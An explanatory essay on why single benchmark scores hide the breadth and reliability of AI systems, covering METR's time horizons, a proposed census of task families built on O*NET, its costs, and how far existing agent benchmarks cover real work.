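# Measuring the breadth and reliability of AI capability: counts of task families and repeated runs

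## What does a capability score leave out?

Benchmarks are the main way to judge what an AI system can do. A benchmark is a set of tasks with fixed instructions and fixed scoring, so that testers can compare systems on the same work. The published result is usually one number per system, such as 60%, which depends on how hard the tasks were and how often the system completed them. It gives little information about breadth (how many kinds of task the system can do) or reliability (whether it succeeds every time on repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions).

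A task is one specific piece of work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Another requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies on past data, about eight hours' work for a professional. Tasks of the same kind, which presumably draw on the same abilities, form a task family. Reconciling accounts would be one family, and converting data files between formats would be another.

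A language model by itself only produces text. To work on tasks like these, it needs a harness (METR calls it a "scaffold"), the program that gives the model tools, controls what information reaches it and runs its actions. A run is one complete attempt at one task by the model and its harness. Each run ends in a score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Some tasks are scored on a sliding scale instead, such as the speed of the finished program. For those, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold near human performance and counted any result that reached it as a success.

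All of this fits in a table with a row for each task, a column for each run, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. The average along a row estimates the success probability p for that task, which is the share of runs in which the system would succeed in the long run. The average over the whole table is the benchmark score. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, and METR now does six runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a tester tries each task only once, the table has a single column and every estimate of p is either 0 or 1.

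The average can be weighted. Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four counts twice as much as a family of one, rather than four times as much. But very different tables can still produce the same score under any fixed set of weights. In an unweighted average, for example, rearranging the ones and zeros leaves the score unchanged.

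### Three systems that all score 60%

Take an invented benchmark with ten task families of ten tasks each, and three systems.

System A solves every task in six of the families on every run, and none in the other four. Its success probability is 1 on 60 tasks and 0 on 40, so its expected score is (60 × 1 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 60%.

System B has a success probability of 0.6 on all 100 tasks. Its expected score is (100 × 0.6) / 100 = 60%.

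System C solves the same six of the ten tasks in each family on every run and always fails the other four. Across the ten families, it solves 60 of the 100 tasks, so its expected score is again 60%.

Breadth is the share of task families in which a system reaches a stated success rate. If that rate is 60%, A reaches it in six of ten families, and B and C reach it in all ten. If the rate is 80%, A still reaches it in six families but B and C reach it in none, so a breadth figure means little without the success rate it is based on.

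If each system tries a randomly chosen task from the 100 five times, A has a 60% chance of succeeding on all five runs, because it always solves 60 of the tasks and always fails the other 40. The same reasoning gives 60% for C. For B, the chance is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, if the runs are independent of one another.

| System | Expected score | Families at 60% or better | Families at 80% or better | Five successes in a row on a random task |
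|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B | 60% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.8% |
| C | 60% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 60% |

The three systems suit different uses. A can be trusted with work in its six task families but is not useful outside them. C is also dependable, but only once its user has learned which tasks in each family it fails. B is a poor choice for unattended work, but it is clearly the best of the three for a user who can easily check answers and try again, because it solves 99% of tasks at least once in five attempts, while A and C never exceed 60%.

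A single run of each task would identify A, which would have no successes in four families, but it would not settle which of the other two systems was B and which was C. Both would have successes spread across all ten families, with exactly six per family for C and about six for B. A second run of every task would separate them, because C would get the same result on every task, while B's two results would agree on only 52% of the tasks.

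In a July 2026 note on measuring AI agents, METR tentatively suggests that the average is enough if either every task is worth the same or the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system. A and C do not share an order of difficulty, since each always solves 24 tasks that the other always fails. Even if every task is worth the same, the average is not enough when repeated success has a value of its own. METR observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, but the two gains count equally in an average.

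### How METR measures difficulty

Difficulty has had more attention than breadth or reliability. The best-known measure of it is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a system has a predicted 50% chance of success. A system with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours, which doesn't necessarily mean that it can work unattended for that long.

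The calculation has three steps. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks. Finally it fits a curve that relates success to length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

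Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit produces h and β for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. At 80% success, the quantity inside σ is about 1.39, so if β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that a one-hour horizon would shrink to less than a minute at 99% success. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and which a few broken tasks could distort.

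In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports the new value in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

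Estimates of horizons this long are rough. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the human time by a given factor also doesn't always make a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that it does and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5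 hours.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show how broad a system's abilities are, because it describes only the tasks used to measure it, and METR's are mostly software tasks. Epoch AI, borrowing an example from Tamay Besiroglu, notes that the same method applied to chess would have given the AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The same essay points out that in 2025, when the best horizon on METR's suite was around an hour, the leading systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores that took people a median of 112 seconds. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Its November update already shows uneven performance across tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models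 to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The "50%" in the name could mean that the system always solves half the tasks of that length, or that it solves each of them half the time, which is the same difference in reliability as between B and C. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each task in the mixed group had a success probability of 0.5, the chance of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen task would be about 34%, compared with 50% for a system that always solved half the tasks and 3% for one that solved each task half the time.

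The gap between solving a task sometimes and solving it reliably can be wider on longer tasks. Ajeya Cotra, in her March 2026 post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, looked at the 19 tasks in METR's suite estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Which count matters depends on whether someone will check the work.

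### Why breadth and reliability are uninstrumented

Testers have a rough way to measure difficulty, with a unit, a named suite of tasks and a chart that METR keeps up to date. They have no agreed unit for breadth or reliability, no agreed list of what to sample and no routine for reporting them.

Breadth is less well measured than reliability. Its natural unit is the task family, but nobody has settled where one family ends and the next begins. Kwa and colleagues sorted their tasks into families to set weights and calculate error bars, not to count the kinds of work a system can do. A count would also need a sampling frame, the list from which a tester draws tasks or families, which determines the population a result can apply to. Benchmark builders have mostly chosen tasks that are practical to score. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes most benchmarking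 to date as relatively narrow in scope, giving bug fixes, mathematics problems and written reports as examples, and leaves open whether success on such tasks carries over to whole jobs.

The data needed to measure reliability often exist already. Success probability makes sense for any task that a tester can repeat, and METR runs each task six times and colors the tasks in its interactive chart by success rate. But testers lack a convention for how many runs to make, which conditions to hold fixed, and which summary to report beside the average. Without one, a reader who wants to know how often a system succeeds five times in a row has to calculate it from the run data, if the tester has released them.

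These gaps matter when people use a score to make decisions. An employer needs to know whether a system can do every part of a job reliably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of overall capability. Forecasters who extend a benchmark trend assume that it holds for other work and at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at 80% success such extrapolations give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google sees in its own. Developers also tie safety measures to capability thresholds. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above an earlier model on checkable tasks, based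 primarily on one task and information from Anthropic. A low average score also gives little reassurance about dangerous acts, since one success in several attempts may be enough.

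## What would a census of task families count, and why is there no standard one?

A census of task families is a list meant to cover every family in a stated domain, with a measured result for each. The domain might be all paid work done on computers, or only the work of one accounting firm. AI testing has no standard census, although researchers have distinguished breadth from skill for several years. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind rated AI systems separately for performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, ranks near the top for performance but counts as narrow.

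In this scheme, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system would match the median skilled adult on most tasks and an "Expert" one would reach the 90th percentile. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to the simple division into narrow and general and proposed five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Both versions require a list of tasks and a way to count them, because without these "most tasks" has no definite meaning.

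### A formula for breadth

A simple formula for breadth adds up the weights of the families in which a system does well enough:

$$B(\tau) = \sum_{f} w_f \,\mathbf{1}[\,s_f \ge \tau\,], \qquad \sum_f w_f = 1$$

Here s_f is the system's success rate in family f, the average of its success probability p over the family's tasks. The threshold τ is the success rate that counts as good enough. The bracketed term equals 1 if the family reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If the weights w_f are all equal, B is the share of families that pass.

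Suppose a hypothetical system has success rates of 0.9 in software, 0.7 in accounting, 0.55 in legal drafting and 0.3 in negotiation. If the four families are weighted equally, its breadth is 75% at a threshold of 0.5, which three families reach, and 25% at a threshold of 0.8, which only software reaches.

Now suppose the tester splits software into five families, and the system succeeds 90% of the time in each. The list then has eight families, of which seven reach 0.5 and five reach 0.8. The tester could instead keep the original four families and weight them by their share of working hours, say 8% for software, 30% for accounting, 12% for legal drafting and 50% for negotiation. Breadth at 0.5 is then 8 + 30 + 12 = 50%, and at 0.8 it is 8%.

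| How the families count | Breadth at 0.5 | Breadth at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Four families, equal weights | 75% | 25% |
| Software split into five, equal weights | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Four families, weights of 8, 30, 12 and 50% | 50% | 8% |

The system is the same in every row, but its measured breadth ranges from 8% to 87.5% because of choices unrelated to what it can do.

### The choices behind the number

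Splitting software into five families can be reasonable, since web development and database design are different kinds of work. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the OECD, treats two mental abilities as distinct if a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. Applied strictly to tasks, this test would keep creating new families indefinitely, because a system can succeed with one spreadsheet and fail with the next. A looser version would put two tasks in one family if success at one strongly predicts success at the other across many systems. The grouping would then depend on which systems exist at the time. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s and took about 20 more years to match people at Go, so for most of that time the two games looked like separate families. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned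 both with a single method.

People also disagree about where a piece of work belongs, even when given a fixed list. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to match chatbot conversations to a list of 332 work activities. Agreement was only about 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they attributed to unclear boundaries between activities. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work, had a similar problem assigning tasks to groups of occupations, because managing and formatting files could reasonably have gone into several groups.

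Good weights make the boundaries between families matter less. If software gets 8% of the total because it accounts for 8% of working hours, splitting it into five families just divides that 8%, and breadth stays the same as long as the system does equally well in all five. With equal weights, whoever draws up the list also sets the weights. Weights could also be based on wages, which would suit someone interested in economic value, while a regulator worried about dangerous uses might put nearly all the weight on a few families. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by the importance of an activity to that occupation. They caution that the result only approximates an activity's relative importance and doesn't give the number of people who do it.

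The threshold depends on the use, especially on whether someone will check the work. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each family and requires a system to pass all of them to reach a given level. The invented system would fail that rule even if every threshold were 0.5, because it falls short in negotiation. A January 2026 Anthropic report on the use of its Claude models instead estimated how much of each occupation Claude can perform by weighting tasks by importance and success rate, with partial credit for partial success. With equal weights, this approach gives the invented system 61%. But that is its average score, and systems A and B in the earlier example tied on that measure. Testers could instead publish breadth at every threshold, which takes no extra runs.

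A tester also has to decide how many tasks to try in each family, because small samples can badly distort the measured breadth. Suppose the tester draws five tasks at random from each of the four families and runs each task once. To reach 0.8, a family needs at least four successes. Accounting, with a true success rate of 0.7, would reach that threshold 53% of the time, and legal drafting 26% of the time. On average, the tester would report a breadth of 43% when the truth is 25%. At a threshold of 0.5, the average reported breadth would be 65%, below the true 75%. With 25 tasks per family, accounting would wrongly pass at 0.8 only 19% of the time. Repeating the original five tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because a system that always fails certain tasks will fail them again.

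Existing collections of professional tasks have few tasks per occupation by this standard. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has 220 public tasks from 44 occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, which adds 83 tasks and 36 occupations. Together, the two collections average fewer than four tasks per occupation.

### Official lists of work

All of these choices assume that the tester has a sampling frame. The most developed one is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. It describes work at four levels of detail:

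| Level | Entries | Place in the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized work activities | 41 | The broadest level, shared by many occupations |
| Intermediate work activities | 332 | Each belongs to one generalized activity |
| Detailed work activities | 2,087 | Each belongs to one intermediate activity |
| Task statements | 18,838 | Each belongs to one occupation |

These counts come from the database's files *Task Statements*, *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* and *GWAs to IWAs*. A task statement is a phrase such as "prepare adjusting journal entries", which is listed under accountants. It has no fixed instruction or scoring, so despite its name it is closer to a task family than to a task. A tester would have to write specific journal-entry problems for it.

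The broader levels exist because an earlier government list, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, described each job separately. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), critics complained that it had no common language for comparing jobs. O\*NET's activities provide one, but none of the levels is an obvious unit for a census. Task statements repeat similar work under different occupations, while one of the 41 generalized activities, "Getting Information", is so broad that a single success rate for it would mean little. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 332 intermediate activities as a compromise.

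Families in O\*NET also overlap. *Tasks to DWAs*, the file that connects task statements to detailed activities, has 24,087 links, so some statements count toward more than one activity. Many statements combine several pieces of work. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) broke the statements into 15,989 "atomic" activities and added 1,113 more general ones to group them. They assumed that if AI can do a general activity, it can probably do the specific kinds beneath it, unless there is evidence otherwise. This assumption would save a census much testing, but whether AI can do those specific activities is part of what a census is supposed to find out.

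Wang and colleagues favor O\*NET because it describes human work, independently of what AI developers have chosen to build. It also includes work that nobody has tried to give to AI, and it connects to official figures on employment and pay. But it changes slowly, and partly because of editorial rules. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, point to the limits of survey data and infrequent updates, and propose using job advertisements as well. According to the database's record of content updates, raising the minimum relevance rating for keeping a task statement from 10% to 25% affected 466 statements in 228 occupations beyond those already due for an update. Such an edit could change an AI system's measured breadth even if the system stayed the same.

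### Logs of what people ask AI to do

A census could instead start from what people already use AI for. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, argue that tests should reflect everyday use rather than abstract ideas of intelligence. They used Anthropic data that matched more than four million Claude prompts to O\*NET tasks, and found that the 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all use. They sorted these tasks into six capabilities: summarizing, technical assistance, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. This short list would cover much of what current users want.

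Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft studied 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Their score for how far AI applies to an occupation resembles the breadth formula, since it adds up the weights of the occupation's activities and includes a term that is either 0 or 1. But that term depends on use, and is 1 only if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of what people do with Copilot. The score multiplies this term by measures of how often Copilot completes the work and how much of the activity it can handle. An activity that nobody uses Copilot for therefore adds nothing to the score, even if Copilot could do it.

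This is a serious problem for a census because people tend to use AI for work it already does well. In the Copilot data, the activities people asked about more often tended to be those where the AI could handle more of the work, with a correlation of 0.64. Suppose users of the invented system spend 60% of their time with it on software, 25% on legal drafting, 10% on accounting and 5% on negotiation. Weighted by use, its breadth would be 95% at a threshold of 0.5, even though it usually fails at negotiation.

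The products that companies sell are similarly concentrated. Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 AI applications into their list of activities, and 92% fell under 6.8% of the activities. An activity may have no applications because AI can't do it, because nobody would pay for it, or because people want a human to take responsibility for it.

Usage also varies between products and over time. In the Claude data, about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) made the same calculation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got 0.4%. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that use of its chatbot had become more diverse since November, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from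 24% of traffic to 19%. Logs are a good source of weights for a company that wants to know how well a product serves its present users, but a poor guide to the work those users have given up on using it for.

### Abilities or tasks?

Hernández-Orallo prefers a list of 14 abilities, including planning, navigation and modeling other minds, to a count of tasks. He points out that employers and schools mostly test people for abilities and skills, and only occasionally on the specific tasks of a job. Success at one task is also weak evidence about others. Robots have vacuumed floors for years, but when he wrote, none could clear a table full of objects. Tasks change quickly too, and developers can build a system to pass a particular test. Several systems built this way did well on human intelligence tests but could do nothing else.

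One of his reasons for distrusting comparisons with people is now outdated. He argued that "AI can do A and B" usually meant that one system did A and another did B, but developers now offer single models for a very wide range of work. His warning about borrowing lists of abilities from psychology still applies, because psychologists may treat two skills as one ability when people who have one usually have the other, but a machine can have either alone.

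Newer lists of abilities differ in what they include. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, list ten faculties, among them attention and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its ten domains from a theory of human intelligence. A census based on a list of ten would take much less work than one based on a list of thousands, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that ability tests can't replace tests of the actual work a system will do.

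Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard make the opposite case in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025). They argue that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to evaluate a model, and that tests of intelligence don't predict usefulness very well anyway. The models that scored best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, were not always the ones people preferred in side-by-side comparisons. They define generality as expected performance over a range of tasks:

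$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that determines how often each task comes up. The paper illustrates the idea with engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who assumes that only handball and badminton matter builds a robot that can't play polo. An engineer who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" also fails, because the three sports place conflicting demands on the design. An engineer who aims for performance across all three succeeds without either assumption. The paper also extends a result from learning theory that testing on many tasks gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new ones.

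That guarantee only covers new tasks drawn from the same Q, and the paper doesn't specify Q for real work. It calls for a "diverse and representative sample", but a sample can only be representative of a defined population, which requires a sampling frame. The definition is also an average. The paper acknowledges this drawback and adds a measure of how neatly success falls off as tasks get harder. This still doesn't measure breadth, because systems A and B could have the same curve if the tasks in every family are equally hard.

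Dhar and colleagues are right that people who want to know what work a system can do should test it on work. Ability tests are more useful for explaining why a system fails. O\*NET is the strongest candidate for the list of task families, at least for paid work, because nobody designed it around AI's strengths.

### Scoring and a moving target

O\*NET names task families but provides no way to score them. A tester can check software by running it, and can check a reconciled account against the correct balance. But a legal draft needs a lawyer to read it, and a negotiation needs someone on the other side, whose skill and mood affect the result. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark developers have chosen tasks more for convenience than for economic value, strongly preferring work with clear instructions and easily checked results. By the count in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services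 LLM Evaluation* (2026), public benchmarks touch only 24 of O\*NET's 41 generalized activities.

Testers could use a language model as a cheap judge, but some results are hard for anyone to judge. Tomlinson and colleagues used a model to decide whether Copilot had completed each user's task. When two researchers checked this method on WildChat conversations, agreement between the model and people was 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another, on the same scale as before. Agreement between people was also low, at 0.25. Part of the difficulty is that a chat log doesn't always show what the user wanted. A census could avoid this problem by using clear instructions and a detailed marking scheme. Leaving out the task families that are hard to score would probably make systems look more broadly capable than they are, because developers can also train models more easily on work that a computer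 can check.

The list of tasks also changes over time. In Tomlinson and colleagues' data, the number of activities that made up three quarters of what users wanted grew from 20 to 28 within nine months. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 release updated "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations. Hernández-Orallo notes that some new tasks are done only by machines, and a list of human jobs would miss these. A census that keeps its original list gradually stops describing real work, but if the list changes every year, a rise in breadth might come from the changes to the list. Statistical agencies face the same problem with price indexes, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. One remedy is to measure the old and new baskets side by side for a period. A census could do the same with its task lists, though this would require some extra runs.

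### What a census would cost

Wang and colleagues identified 5,806 O\*NET task statements, from 743 occupations, that involve using a computer. If a tester treated each statement as a family, wrote five tasks for it and ran each task five times, testing one system would take 5,806 × 5 × 5 = 145,150 runs. At an assumed $5 a run, that would cost about $726,000. The cost depends heavily on how broad the families are. Using all 332 intermediate activities as families instead would take 8,300 runs and cost $41,500, although five tasks could hardly represent an activity that broad.

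Human comparison data would cost more than the runs. The plan includes 29,030 different tasks. According to *Joules-to-GDP*, the median GDPval task takes an expert 2.34 hours and the median GDPWorks task takes 4. If one expert did each task once, at an assumed $100 an hour, this would cost about $6.8 million using GDPval's median time and $11.6 million using GDPWorks'. Someone would also have to write the tasks, collect source files and draw up the marking schemes. To compare systems with the 90th percentile of skilled adults, as the "Expert" level in *Levels of AGI* requires, a tester would need many people per task. Even ten people per task would cost about $68 million using GDPval's median time.

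A tester wouldn't have to pay for all of this, because a complete list lets them test a random sample. With 400 of the 5,806 families, the unweighted share that pass would be within about five percentage points of the full result 95% of the time. The runs would cost $50,000 per system, and one expert attempt at each task would cost about $470,000 at GDPval's pace. Sampling wouldn't correct the errors that come from having only five tasks in each family, but the money saved could pay for more tasks per family.

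These sums are large for a university group but not for a government or a major AI company, and much of the human data could be reused from one system to the next, so cost alone doesn't explain why there is no census of computer work. More likely, there is none because no one is responsible for producing it. Wang and colleagues observe that even the benchmarks aimed at real work have no standard way of categorizing it, which makes their results hard to combine. A research group can publish a new benchmark without solving that problem, and a developer has little commercial reason to pay for a catalog of what its models can't do.

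The Labor Department already funds a list of work tasks, O\*NET, through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. The August 2026 release included new ratings of task statements for 205 occupations. But the program exists to support a skilled workforce, and it doesn't include testing AI systems.

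## How much of human work do existing benchmarks cover?

Nobody has tested AI across all of O\*NET, but researchers can check how much of it existing benchmarks cover together. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues did this for 43 benchmarks of AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. Agents are systems that work through a task in many steps, for example by operating a web browser.

### What the agent benchmarks reach

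Many of those tasks are similar, so Wang and colleagues didn't classify all of them. They took tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added almost no new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then matched each task's instruction to one or more places in two classifications built from O\*NET. One sorts work by domain, from 23 job families such as management down to individual task statements. The other sorts it by skill, the paper's term for the 41 generalized work activities. GPT-5 found a valid match for 91.2% of tasks by domain and 95.5% by skill.

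The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the matches. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 92% and 93% of the time. Either way, up to about one match in ten is doubtful.

Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. Skill coverage is higher because even a task from a narrow occupation can involve several general activities, such as getting information and analyzing data.

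Within the covered domains, the examples are very unevenly spread. Most involve programming or mathematics, although computer and mathematical occupations account for only 7.6% of US employment. Some other job families consist mostly of digital work, which an agent could in principle attempt, but have very few examples:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
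|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

These shares are out of 19,179 examples, presumably counting a task once for each domain it matches, so legal work has about 58 examples. The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They focus heavily on "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", though these represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance to each job. They include very little that involves dealing with other people.

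Wang and colleagues acknowledge one defense of this emphasis on programming, which is that an agent that writes good software can use it to do other kinds of work. But a programming benchmark doesn't test whether the agent understands that other work well enough to write the right software.

A benchmark can cover many domains with few tasks. SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs in software projects, has 2,294 tasks and covers 13.0% of domains and 17.1% of skills. GDPval has only 220 public tasks but covers 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills.

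### What "covered" means

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). GDPval alone covers 11 job families (47.8%), so the other 42 benchmarks add only two.

Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of categories that have a match. In the notation of the breadth formula, with F families and m_f matched tasks in family f, this is

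$$C = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \mathbf{1}[\,m_f \ge 1\,]$$

One example is enough for a job family to count as covered, since neither the definition nor the appendix sets a higher minimum. The analysis includes only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, but they cover five families.

Because the threshold is so low, a few wrong matches could change the result. According to the appendix, people and GPT-5 disagreed mainly over two benchmarks, ColBench and GAIA, because their instructions have little connection to a real workplace. For instance, a request to build a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming. Both are also among the benchmarks with the widest domain coverage. ColBench covers 10 of the 23 job families, even though it is a software engineering benchmark.

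Coverage also depends heavily on how broad the categories of work are. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) describes BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from 238 business school cases in 18 disciplines. One question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker, and another for advice on whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with others. The questions touch 24 of O\*NET's 41 generalized work activities (59%), 55 of the 332 intermediate ones (17%) and 108 of the 2,087 detailed ones (5%).

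These figures don't depend on whether a system can do the work. The coverage formula uses task counts, while the breadth formula uses success rates, so a benchmark's coverage would stay the same even if every system failed every task in it. In the earlier invented example, testing the system in all four families gives 100% coverage, but its breadth at a threshold of 0.8 is 25%.

The success rate on BusinessCaseBench depends on whether an answer must be complete to count as a success. Patel and colleagues turned each instructor's solution into a checklist and had a language model mark the answers against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 88.4% of the criteria on average but gave a fully complete answer to only 49.6% of the questions. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 87.2% and 47.6%. The stricter score is probably too harsh for open-ended questions, where a good answer can omit something the instructor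 included, but it is more relevant for work that nobody will check.

### Benchmarks that start from occupations

*GDPval* (2025) is one of several benchmarks that try to represent paid work more deliberately. It covers the highest-earning knowledge occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. These 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Graders compare an AI system's work with a professional's without being told which is which.

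Gizmodo reported that when GDPval launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the public tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. Those models are now well behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, was still running GDPval tasks in September, when GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. Turn counts measure how long the models worked, not how many tasks they did well. The tester's GDPval ranking doesn't give a success rate either, because it uses Elo ratings, which compare models with one another.

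The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects that freelancers have already done for pay. Scale AI, which built it with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief and a price. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, including work in animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI system's work is at least as good as the professional's.

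The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. In the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1% because the judges had then scored it on only 218 of the projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The newer models also had a better harness, in which a second agent criticized the work before the first one submitted it, so not all of the gain comes from the models.

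In late 2025, the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both compare AI work with a professional's. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* attributes part of this gap to each benchmark using a custom set of tasks. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of visual and audio work, which requires skill with professional software, while GDPval has more of the documents and spreadsheets that language models handle well. Neither score is a good estimate of AI performance on digital work as a whole.

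Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In a real job, someone often has to work out what the task is and find the information for it. High scores would therefore not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) covers more occupations by testing something much narrower, which is how well models answer six-option multiple-choice questions from memory. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj wrote 480 questions for 116 occupations, using documents from regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies. They divided the questions among 21 major occupational groups in proportion to each group's total pay. A typical question asks what limit a vet should observe for anesthetic gas in the air. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 62.4%,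 followed by GPT-5.4 at 60.3%.

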